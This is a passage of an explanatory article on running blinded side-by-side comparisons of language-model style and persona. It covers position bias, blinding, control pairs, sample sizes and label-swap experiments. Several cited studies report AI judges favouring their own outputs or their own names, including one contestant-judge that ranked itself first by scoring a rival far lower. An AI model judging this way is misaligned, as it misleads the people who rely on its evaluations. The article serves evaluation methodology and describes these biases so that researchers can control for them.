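# Blinded side-by-side comparison of the style and persona of language model outputs

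## What is hidden, what is compared and what the comparison can answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, differ in writing style as well as accuracy. In a blinded side-by-side comparison of style, a judge, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt without knowing which model or instruction produced each one. The judge then says how the answers differ, or which has more of some quality. Researchers use these comparisons to describe tone, wording, formatting and apparent personality, and to work out which of these traits belong to a model and which come from the prompt.

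In a hypothetical comparison, a user asks, "My sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. Is it dead?" and receives two answers without model names.

> Answer A: No, the smell is acetone, which a starter gives off when it runs short of food. Discarding most of it and feeding the rest with flour and water twice a day should make the smell fade within a few days.

> Answer B: Good news, your starter is almost certainly fine! That smell is **acetone**, and it just means the little guy is hungry. Throw out most of him, feed what's left with flour and water twice a day, and he should smell like himself again in a few days. What kind of flour are you using?

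A baker would do the same thing after reading either answer, but the two differ in style, meaning the manner of an answer, including its wording, tone, length and formatting. A is clipped and plain, while B has an exclamation mark, a word in bold, a running joke about the starter as a pet and a question at the end. The line between style and content is not always clear. A opens with a flat "No" and B with "almost certainly fine", and a strict reader could call that a difference in substance.

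### Persona, default character and instructions

A persona is the apparent personality or role that an answer conveys, such as a brisk expert in A or an encouraging friend in B. A judge can report this impression from the text without any theory of what goes on inside the model. Some papers use the word differently. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses it for the characters that a model learns to simulate from its training text. Developers then refine one of these characters, "the Assistant". *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the approach of a single reply, which a good adviser would change from one person to the next.

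The default character of a model is the style and persona it shows without a persona instruction. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied three openly available models and found that they could take on many personas but typically defaulted to a helpful assistant identity. Developers cultivate that identity in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Judging by the models' internal activity, Gemma's default was close to traits such as "calm" and "methodical", while Llama's was close to "diplomatic" and "supportive".

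A persona instruction is text in the prompt that tells the model what personality or role to adopt. It often sits in the system prompt, where a developer tells the model how to behave before the user's message. Lu and colleagues used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. To capture the default persona, they used neutral lines such as "Respond as yourself", or no system prompt. Nathan Lambert's *Character training*, a February 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects, calls system prompts the easiest way to change a model's character quickly. Answer B may therefore come from a model that is chirpy by default, or from the model that wrote Answer A with one extra line telling it to be warm and encouraging, and a reader cannot tell which from the two texts alone.

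They also cannot show whether either model would write the same thing again. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Someone who asks the sourdough question five times will usually get five somewhat different texts. Answers from commercial services can vary even at "temperature zero", the setting at which the software should always take the most likely token, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

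*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured within-model variation, the differences between one model's repeated answers to the same prompt. It ran each of ten creativity prompts 100 times on each of 12 models. Within-model variation accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in how much the models produced. Friendliness may vary more or less than that. Either way, a single A and a single B can differ by chance, and sampling each model only once gives no way to detect this.

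### A loose vocabulary

Different papers use "personality", "character", "tone" and "vibe" with overlapping meanings. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines a vibe as an axis, perceptible to people, along which two texts can differ. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses "personality trait" for any characteristic that distinguishes one model's responses from other models' and that people do not commonly consider a capability.

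These two definitions require different evidence. The sourdough pair is enough to show a vibe, because B is visibly friendlier. But a personality trait in the *Feedback Forensics* sense is a claim about a model's responses across many prompts, relative to the other models in the study, so one pair can't establish it. If every chatbot in the study ended its answers with a question, that habit would not count as a personality trait of any of them. The word "trait" on its own means only one nameable dimension on which two answers can differ, such as formal versus friendly.

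### Preference, description and attribution

A judge comparing outputs A and B can answer three different kinds of question: which output is better or which the judge would rather receive (preference), which has more of a named trait (description), and which model wrote each, going by the text alone (attribution).

A judge's preference between two responses, description of their style and guess at which model wrote them can vary independently. For example, a professional baker may prefer response A because it wastes no time, but find B friendlier. A nervous beginner may agree that B is friendlier and prefer it. Neither needs to have any idea which model wrote either response. A heavy user of chatbots may correctly recognise the closing question in B as a habit of one particular model, even if the question doesn't affect which response he prefers.

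Suppose that one model wrote both answers, but was given a persona instruction for B. B is still the friendlier answer, but a reader who concluded that it came from a friendlier model would be wrong, and could not have discovered the mistake by reading the answers more carefully.

A single vote for the "better" answer can hide differences that more specific questions would show. Kumar and colleagues had people with experience of giving advice rank unlabelled replies twice, once by what the person seeking advice would want now and once by what would help that person make progress in the longer term. In one of their studies, 159 raters ranked a specially trained model above its starting version on longer-term help but ranked the two about equally on immediate preference. They also perceived more potential harm in the trained model's replies.

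### Why researchers compare pairs and hide the names

Almost any judge could say without hesitation which of two answers, A or B, is friendlier. If judges instead scored one answer at a time, whether B got a five or a six out of seven for friendliness would depend on what each judge thinks a six looks like, and that varies between judges.

Pairwise comparison dates back at least to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment. Educational researchers later asked judges to compare students' work in pairs and combined the verdicts into a common scale, as *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recounts. The same paper cites an experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5 judged how difficult questions were. Its judgments correlated with difficulty at 0.40 when it compared questions in pairs, but at only 0.18 when it scored them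 separately.

Comparison seems to help human raters too. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that people rating image captions worked faster and agreed more when they made comparisons than when they gave scores, though the study had only eight raters. The evidence closest to persona comes from Kumar and colleagues, who had two language-model judges assess how comforting a reply was and how far it supported the reader's own informed choice. The judges agreed on the direction of the difference in 75% of pairs when they scored replies separately, and in 88% when they compared each reply directly with a human-written one.

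Comparison may have a smaller advantage over direct scoring with recent judges. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) built a scale from comparisons made by five model judges and tested it against people's emotional ratings of news items. The scale did 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points better than direct scoring by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks differ too much to tell whether better judges explain the narrower gap.

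Comparing answers in pairs can make a model judge easier to sway with style than scoring each answer separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer that a judge had rejected and rewrote it to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The judges then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing pairs, but in 9% when scoring separately. In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, and the judges were told to consider nothing else. When comparing pairs, they declared a tie at most 7% of the time, although they were allowed to, while separate scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases.

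Sensitivity to tone is a serious defect when measuring quality, but it is the reason to use pairs when describing style. Judges' reluctance to declare a tie is a problem for both purposes, because a judge who will not call two answers equally formal will report a difference that is not there. A comparison also gives no absolute level, so finding that B is friendlier than A does not establish whether B is especially friendly.

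Blinding means hiding from the judge which model or which instruction produced each answer. A judge who sees "Claude" above an answer may find it warm because what she has heard about Claude leads her to expect warmth. Similarly, if she knows that B's model was instructed to be encouraging, she will probably notice the encouragement before what the answer says about flour.

### A distinctive style is hard to hide

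It is easy to remove a model's name from its outputs, but removing its writing habits is much harder and would defeat the purpose of a study of style, which is to examine those habits.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked experienced professionals to rank unlabelled work by models and by people. They removed model names from the files but acknowledge that the experts may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers left these cues in place to avoid altering the samples.

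A strong language model can often tell from style alone which lab's model wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single text, with no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its accuracy on texts from eight other labs was 35% at best. The texts were stories, news articles and op-eds, which give a reader more evidence than an answer of a few sentences, and a human judge might do far worse. But when the judge is a frontier model, removing the labels cannot be relied on to hide where an answer came from.

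*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that authorship can affect a verdict on something else, rather than only that a judge can name the author when asked. It examined a dataset in which people had picked the better of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. A simple classifier could tell from the wording which of seven systems had written a description with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. A rule that ignored the video and the text, and always picked whichever system won more often overall, matched the human choice in 66% of pairs. This was roughly as well as judges that the researchers had trained for the task. When the human choice went against the rule, those trained judges still agreed with the rule 63% to 80% of the time, although nobody had told them which system wrote each description.

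Yang and colleagues add that this does not prove that people choose by style. A system that writes better descriptions would also win more often. The concern is that a judge asked about preference could score well by identifying which system wrote each description.

It is harder to keep judges blind to a model's identity when the model has a stable character. If a model writes in much the same way every time, a judge who has read its outputs before can learn to recognize it. Stronger evidence for a distinctive default character therefore means weaker assurance that the judges were blind. If no judge can tell the models apart, the blinding is perfect, but there is no distinctive style to describe.

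Whether recognising a model does harm depends on the question. It does none in a test of attribution, which measures recognition. In a preference vote, it lets the model's reputation influence the result. Errors in description can be harder to notice. A judge who thinks she recognises Claude in Answer B may report the warmth she associates with Claude, and she may have the wrong model. Desai and colleagues found that their detectors usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, for Claude.

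The giveaways also go out of date. When told to avoid em dashes, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still produced 9.1 per thousand words in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), while the later GPT-5.4 produced 0.29. A judge who had learned to identify OpenAI models by their em dashes would do badly with GPT-5.4.

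## How to set up a blinded comparison

Suppose two different models wrote the sourdough answers, neither with a persona instruction, and a researcher wants to know whether the model that wrote Answer B is friendlier in general. She needs many more pairs of answers, and she should make most decisions about them before a judge reads any of them.

### Prompts and settings

The choice of prompts determines how widely the result applies. A comparison using two hundred baking questions supports a claim about baking questions. To support a claim about everyday use, the prompts must be a sample of everyday use, including questions about taxes, broken code and break-ups. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of a report from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on all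 similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

The wording of a question matters as well as its topic. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray characters and paraphrases to standard test questions without changing the right answers. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. The paper measured accuracy, and tone may be more or less sensitive to wording. But models probably don't answer "hey is my starter dead??" in quite the same tone as a polite paragraph. It makes sense to include several wordings of each question, as long as the analysis treats them as one group.

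The prompts should also resemble real user requests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may behave differently when the input suggests an evaluation. This best-practice guidance from nine countries and the European Union covers tests of capability, not of how models tend to behave, but its advice on record-keeping also applies here. Researchers should record the exact model version, provider, prompt templates and sampling settings, because two providers can serve the same model in materially different forms and may add their own prompts. For a study of default character, the system prompt should be empty or the same neutral line for every model.

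*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to get one settled answer from each model, unless the model at temperature zero is the thing under study. A model that ends 60% of its answers to a given prompt with a question might do so every time at temperature zero, which would make a mild habit look like a fixed one. In Miller's example with true/false questions, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, which repeated sampling can't reduce.

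Using the same temperature for all models is not obviously fairer than using each provider's default. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* kept the defaults, partly because the same temperature has different effects in different models and partly because users encounter the defaults. Defaults also seem right for comparing default character, although the comparison is then between models together with their providers' settings.

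### Several answers, without names

Drawing several answers to each prompt shows how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging K answers per question divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In his worked example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests of accuracy and found that the variation from repeated answers was typically the larger part, so drawing extra answers is often worthwhile.

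Five answers from each of two models make 25 possible pairs for one prompt. Those pairs reuse the same ten texts, so they carry much less information than 25 independent observations. Pairing the answers at random, so that each appears once, gives five pairs and avoids overstating the sample size.

Next the researcher removes anything that names the source. She can search for model and company names and replace them with a neutral word such as "assistant", using the same rule for every model and logging each change. Deleting a whole sentence, such as "I'm Grok, and I love this question", is riskier because it also removes evidence about tone. She should also hide response times and any visible reasoning.

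A judge can still be unsuitable after names are removed. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was both a contestant and one of three blinded judges. It was the only judge to rank itself first, which it did by giving Claude Opus 5 a score of 6.40, while the other two judges gave 8.15 and 8.29. Using a judge whose developer has no model in the comparison avoids this problem.

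### Order and position bias

Many language-model judges favour either the first or the second answer they are shown. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the same chatbot answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

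Showing the judge the same pair again in the same order will not reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet each had a position bias of more than ten points.

A researcher can't look up a judge's position bias and subtract it, because even the direction of the bias changes with the material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model chose the same position before and after the swap in 300 pairs, and in 273 of them it chose the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to one position in 795 pairs and chose the second in all but one, although Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 4.1 points for it. *Pair Difficulty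 Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found a reversal within one study. In pairs where swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first text in 97% of cases when the texts were school reading passages and in 3% when they were student essays.

Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring either model, but the bias still adds noise. Suppose a judge picks the first output regardless of its content in 30% of pairs, and finds B friendlier in 70% of the rest. With random order, B's win rate is 64% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 70%), so the difference between the models looks smaller than it is.

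With a language-model judge, it is better to show every pair twice, once in each order, in separate calls. Human judges would remember the pair, so each person should see only one order, with half seeing A first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests telling the judge to ignore the order, or making it write out its reasons before the verdict. These may help, but checking whether they did requires comparing the judge's verdicts across the two orders.

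The researcher then needs a rule for verdicts that change with the order of the outputs. Dunlap and colleagues scored any such pair as a tie. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models' ability in Lao, averaged the two verdicts and counted a tie as half a win. Both rules give a tie when the judge picks the output shown first both times, but if output B wins in one order and ties in the other, Dunlap and colleagues' rule gives a tie and averaging gives B three quarters of a win.

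Verdicts often depend on the order in which the outputs are shown. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot answers that contained advertising, and on average 31% of their verdicts failed the swap test. The best judge failed 24% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same slot twice in 79% of pairs on one set of long texts.

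Brocai and Becker argue that such figures make judges look worse than they are, because verdicts change mostly in pairs that are nearly equal. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict in 96% of the pairs that teachers had placed far apart, compared with 66% of the close ones. Across six judges and two collections of texts, consistency on far-apart pairs strongly predicted how well a judge reproduced the human ranking (a correlation of 0.90), while overall consistency predicted it only weakly. A high swap rate alone therefore shouldn't disqualify a judge. This is less reassuring for someone comparing two models whose friendliness differs only slightly, since most of the pairs will be close.

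### The question and the tie

A trait question should name one trait and explain what having more of it looks like. Dunlap and colleagues gave their judges an axis with both ends described, for example "low = formal, high = friendly". This works when the ends are opposites, but a letter from a kind solicitor can be both formal and friendly, and a judge can't place it well on that axis. Asking about formality and friendliness separately would avoid this problem.

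The question also should not give away the expected result. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), the judge read a description of a behaviour and answered "Model A", "Model B" or "neither", without being told which model the researchers expected to show it. To save money, the researchers put up to ten descriptions in one call. That seems risky for closely related traits, because a judge that has just called B warmer may also call it more playful and enthusiastic.

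A rater who answers "neither" when asked which response is friendlier may mean that both are equally friendly or that friendliness isn't relevant, as with two blocks of code. Offering these as separate options keeps pairs where the trait is irrelevant from being counted as evidence that the models are alike.

Language-model judges are reluctant to declare ties, but telling them to do so unless the difference is clear can make them miss real differences. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested a stricter prompt of this kind on a Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters. When two differently worded answers met the same checklist of requirements, the prompt reduced how often the judge declared a winner from 26% of calls to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge's success rate at picking it fell from 94% to 50%, because it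 now called many of those pairs ties too.

The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose judges find B friendlier in 30 of 100 comparisons, find A friendlier in 20 and call the other 50 ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) leaves ties out, which would give B a win rate of 60%. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for both sides, which would give B 55%. The 60% covers only the comparisons in which the judge saw a difference, while the 55% also reflects how often the judge saw none. A report that gives only one of these figures should also give the share of ties.

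### Fixing the analysis in advance

All these rules leave room for choice, and a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can usually find a version that favours her hypothesis. Preregistration means writing down the traits, the exclusions, the treatment of ties and the statistical test before collecting the data. The plan should also cover cases such as refusals and judge responses that the software cannot read. *LaoBench* queried the judge once more after an unreadable response, and recorded a tie if the second response was also unreadable.

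Style studies especially need a correction for multiple comparisons, because there are so many traits to test. If two models are identical and a researcher tests them on 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5% level, she has a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. The correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such analyses, applied one to a published table of nine models' accuracy. Nine models make 36 pairs to compare, and after correction three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant, even though the test had 14,042 questions.

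Researchers who look for traits by reading the answers should test what they find on a separate set of prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines* kept separate test data for this purpose. The International Network gives the same advice about tuning prompts and settings, and says that failing to separate the data is one of the most common and most damaging mistakes.

### Control pairs from the same model

A good way to check the whole setup is to include pairs in which both answers come from the same model under the same settings, without telling the judge.

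The simplest control gives the judge two copies of the same text, so any preference must come from the judge rather than the text. Usami and colleagues call such a preference "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in total darkness. In their main experiment, two Qwen judges compared a total of 408 duplicate pairs and never preferred one copy over the other.

Passing this test proves little, though. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 duplicates of ordinary text. Usami and colleagues then gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist, each in both orders, and it declared a winner every time. In 58 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also picked winners almost every time, but in 27 pairs it chose the same text in both orders. In those pairs it was responding to wording differences that the checklist did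 not capture, which could be what a researcher studying style is looking for.

Two separate samples from one model make a better control for style. The researcher gives the model the same prompt twice, labels the answers X1 and X2 at random, and mixes these pairs in with the real ones. The judge may be right that X1 is friendlier in any one pair, because a model's answers vary. Over many pairs, however, each label should win about half of the untied verdicts.

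If the wins split evenly but ties are rare, the judge is picking up on within-model variation or avoiding ties. Either way, the control provides a baseline. If the judge sees a difference in friendliness in 75% of same-model pairs and 80% of pairs from two models, the 80% is almost no evidence that the models differ. The researcher then has to look at how often the judge picks each model as the friendlier one. If one slot keeps winning in the control, the judge has a position bias. If X1 keeps winning after the order swap, something went wrong before the judging. Perhaps the researcher collected all the X1 answers before the provider updated the model, or cleaned the two batches differently.

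The control is especially useful when the judge writes free descriptions, because a judge may describe one model as playful and the other as reserved when the same model wrote both texts. The contrast may be accurate for those two texts, but it is not evidence of two different characters.

Differences in settings can produce a winner in the same way. *Measured or Real?* (2026) randomly split 16 test configurations into two sets of eight and compared each model's accuracy on one set with its accuracy on the other. With a standard method that pooled the results, the model came out as a stable winner over itself in 18.7% of 9,600 splits. With the paper's own, more cautious method, this happened in 3.6%. These errors were more common for models whose accuracy depended heavily on the configuration, which is a good reason to give both sides of a comparison the same prompts and instructions.

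### Crossing models with persona instructions

B's friendliness could still come from either its model or a hidden line in the system prompt. To separate the two, the researcher runs every model under every persona instruction, including no instruction, on every prompt. The number of answers grows quickly in this crossed design. Four models, five instructions, 200 prompts and five answers per combination make 20,000 answers. Comparing each with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, in both orders, produces 40,000 verdicts. The judge sees the user's question and the two answers but never the persona instruction.

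Here are invented results for two models and two instructions. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer was friendlier than the reference.

| | No persona instruction | "Be warm and encouraging" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Model Y | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Average | 40% | 80% | 60% |

A main effect is the difference one factor makes, averaged over the other factors. Here the main effect of the model is 10 points (65% against 55%), and the main effect of the instruction is 40 points (80% against 40%). Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as they do here, where the instruction adds 30 points for Model X but 50 for Model Y.

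*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* gives the interaction in each cell as the cell's average minus the row average minus the column average plus the overall average. For Model X with no instruction, that is 50 − 65 − 40 + 60 = 5. Model X's default answers are five points friendlier than the two main effects would predict, and Model Y's are five points less friendly than predicted.

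When there is an interaction, a main effect can mislead. The models differ by 10 points on average, but by 20 points by default and not at all under the instruction. The first column is the relevant one for default character. If Model Y had scored 60% under the instruction, the gap would have been 20 points in both columns, with no interaction, and the researcher could say that X's extra friendliness persists under this instruction.

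She could not yet say that it holds under instructions in general, because "Be warm and encouraging" is only one wording of one persona. Prompts can also interact with models. For example, a model may be friendlier than its rivals about bread but not about tax. Some interactions come from the measuring scale. If the reference answer is so cold that any warm reply beats it, both models will score close to 100% under the instruction, however different they are. A reference that wins about half the time leaves room for the scores to differ.

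### Length and formatting

Answer B is longer than Answer A and has a word in bold, and either difference might influence a judge asked about friendliness. Length may be less of a problem than it used to be. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). But they asked about overall quality under a single set of instructions, so a judge asked about friendliness might still mistake length for enthusiasm.

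One way to make outputs similar in format and length is to tell the models to answer, for example, in plain text in under 60 words. But then the study no longer measures the models' default character, since the instruction may change tone as well as length, and some models may follow it better than others. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, strict formatting instructions changed the layout of the ideas and also made them less diverse.

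Another option is to edit the finished texts. Software can strip out bold type and headings, though a list without its markers may become hard to read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests cutting answers to a fixed length before judging. Cutting Answer B to 40 words, the length of Answer A, would remove the friendly question about flour and leave the text ending with "and he should smell". A language model could shorten B more gracefully, but its own style would affect the result.

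The remaining option is to leave the answers unedited and estimate statistically what the verdicts would have been if the answers had matched in length and formatting. But a friendly model may write more because it adds encouragement, and the adjustment would then remove part of the friendliness it was meant to isolate. If one model's answers are always longer, there are also no matched pairs to learn from, so the estimate relies on extrapolation. Usami and colleagues used a simpler, related method and kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 20 words and 25%, so their conclusions cover only such pairs.

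In a study of default character, the main analysis should probably use the unedited answers, because length and bold type are part of style. Adjusting for both can then show how much of the difference in friendliness remains.

### How many comparisons

A small study can easily give the wrong result. If B is really friendlier in 55% of untied comparisons, A will still be rated friendlier more often than B in about three in ten samples of 25 such comparisons.

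Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size, with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. For a win rate near 50%, the number of untied comparisons needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 1.96 / d²

where d is the distance from 50%. The 1.96 in the brackets comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power, while 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 195 comparisons and detecting 55% takes about 780. Detecting 52% would take about 4,900, because halving the distance quadruples the number.

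Votes without a winner add to the total needed. In the public votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed, 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% said that both answers were bad. At those rates, getting 780 votes with a winner would take about 1,210 votes in total. A question about one trait could produce far more or far fewer ties.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but comparisons on the same prompt are not. A question about a dying pet, for example, will tend to bring out the same difference between two models each time they answer it. The within-prompt correlation, r, measures this. It is 0 if verdicts on the same prompt are no more alike than verdicts on different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. Clustering inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, called the design effect, where m is the number of comparisons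 per prompt.

Suppose a comparison uses 200 prompts with five answers from each model, paired off to give 1,000 comparisons. If results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the 1,000 comparisons provide as much information as about 385 independent ones. That is enough to detect a win rate of about 57%, but not 55%.

Drawing more answers to the same prompts soon stops helping. Ten per prompt would give the equivalent of about 435 independent comparisons, and no number could give more than 500 (200 divided by 0.4). To reach 780, the researcher needs more prompts. About 405 would be enough with five answers each. Judging a pair in both orders doesn't add independent comparisons either, because the texts are the same.

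Ignoring clusters can make results look much more certain than they are. When Miller accounted for clustering in three standard tests that contain groups of related questions, the margins of error became 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as wide. Chandrahas's library accounts for clusters by resampling them whole, so all the answers to a prompt stay together.

The right margin of error also depends on which prompts the claim covers. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the naive standard error of the win rate is 1.6 percentage points. It should be about 2.5 points for a claim about all similar prompts, but only about 1.2 points for a claim about these 200 prompts, because the choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty.

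The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption, and the true value will vary by trait. On one mathematics test, Wang found that the noise from the choice of questions was less than half the noise from repeated answers, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.2. Friendliness may depend more on the prompt than mathematical accuracy does. A pilot with a few dozen prompts and several answers to each would give a rough estimate before the researcher pays for the full study. If people judge the pairs, the researcher also has to account for clustering by judge, because someone who finds exclamation marks friendly will do so in every pair.

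## Experiments that hide, reveal or swap model names

Researchers measure how a model's name affects judges by keeping the texts the same and changing only the label. In most of these experiments, judges choose the better text rather than the friendlier one, so the results don't directly apply to judgments of style.

### Real names on the wrong texts

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write short blog posts for the same ten titles. The three models then picked the best post for each title and rated all 30 posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts with no model names, with the true names and with two sets of false names.

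The table gives the share of votes in which each judge picked its own post. A judge choosing at random would pick its own post 33% of the time.

| Judge | No name | True name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 54% as "ChatGPT", 18% as "Gemini" |

Gemini picked its own posts 11% of the time when they were labeled with its own name and 51% of the time when labeled with Claude's. The largest change in any vote was 50 percentage points. Ratings changed much less, by 12 points at most, and informativeness ratings changed more than conciseness ratings. One would expect votes to change more than ratings if the posts were close in quality, because a small shift in ratings would then be enough to change the winner.

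When posts carried false names, all three judges seemed to favour the name "Claude" and disfavour the name "Gemini". This explanation is simpler and fits the votes better than Saraf and colleagues' suggestion that judges favoured the posts they took for their own. Gemini marked its posts down when they carried its own name, and Claude still picked its own posts 54% of the time when they carried ChatGPT's. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 30 posts, and newer models may respond differently to these names.

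Newer models still have such opinions. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other labs' models named it in 15%. Such a preference can depend on which model the judge is told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), the instruction "You are ChatGPT" made GPT favour its own name much more strongly, but "You are not ChatGPT", which contains the same name, had no comparable effect.

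### Labels on selections without a writing style

Self-preference is a language-model judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than other judges do. It is hard to measure on ordinary text because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose story ingredients rather than write stories. Each model received a list of 200 ready-made ingredients, each one sentence long, and chose the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each selection.

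The selections contained none of the models' own wording, but a simple classifier still matched 51% of them to the right model, compared with 10% for guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Much of this difference was deserved. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After Chae and colleagues controlled for how generous each judge was and how good each model's selections were, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 points when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had each put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

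An analysis that kept all ten judges, and so avoided the risk of choosing exclusions to get a desired result, also found no significant self-preference. It allowed the bias to differ between judges and found large differences, so some judges may favour their own selections and others mark them down, even though the average is near zero.

The researchers then added labels to 40 pairs of selections per judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one from another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally when blind. The judge scored every selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", regardless of which was true.

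The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, as the matching was meant to ensure. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised their scores for selections labeled "own" and lowered them for those labeled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" ones. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both, but more for "other" selections.

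The effect also appeared with full texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. It is hard to predict from these scores whether the label would make an answer seem friendlier.

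### Self-preference with the names hidden

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested self-preference on ordinary written answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from 1 (best) to 8. The answers were shown in random order and without model names.

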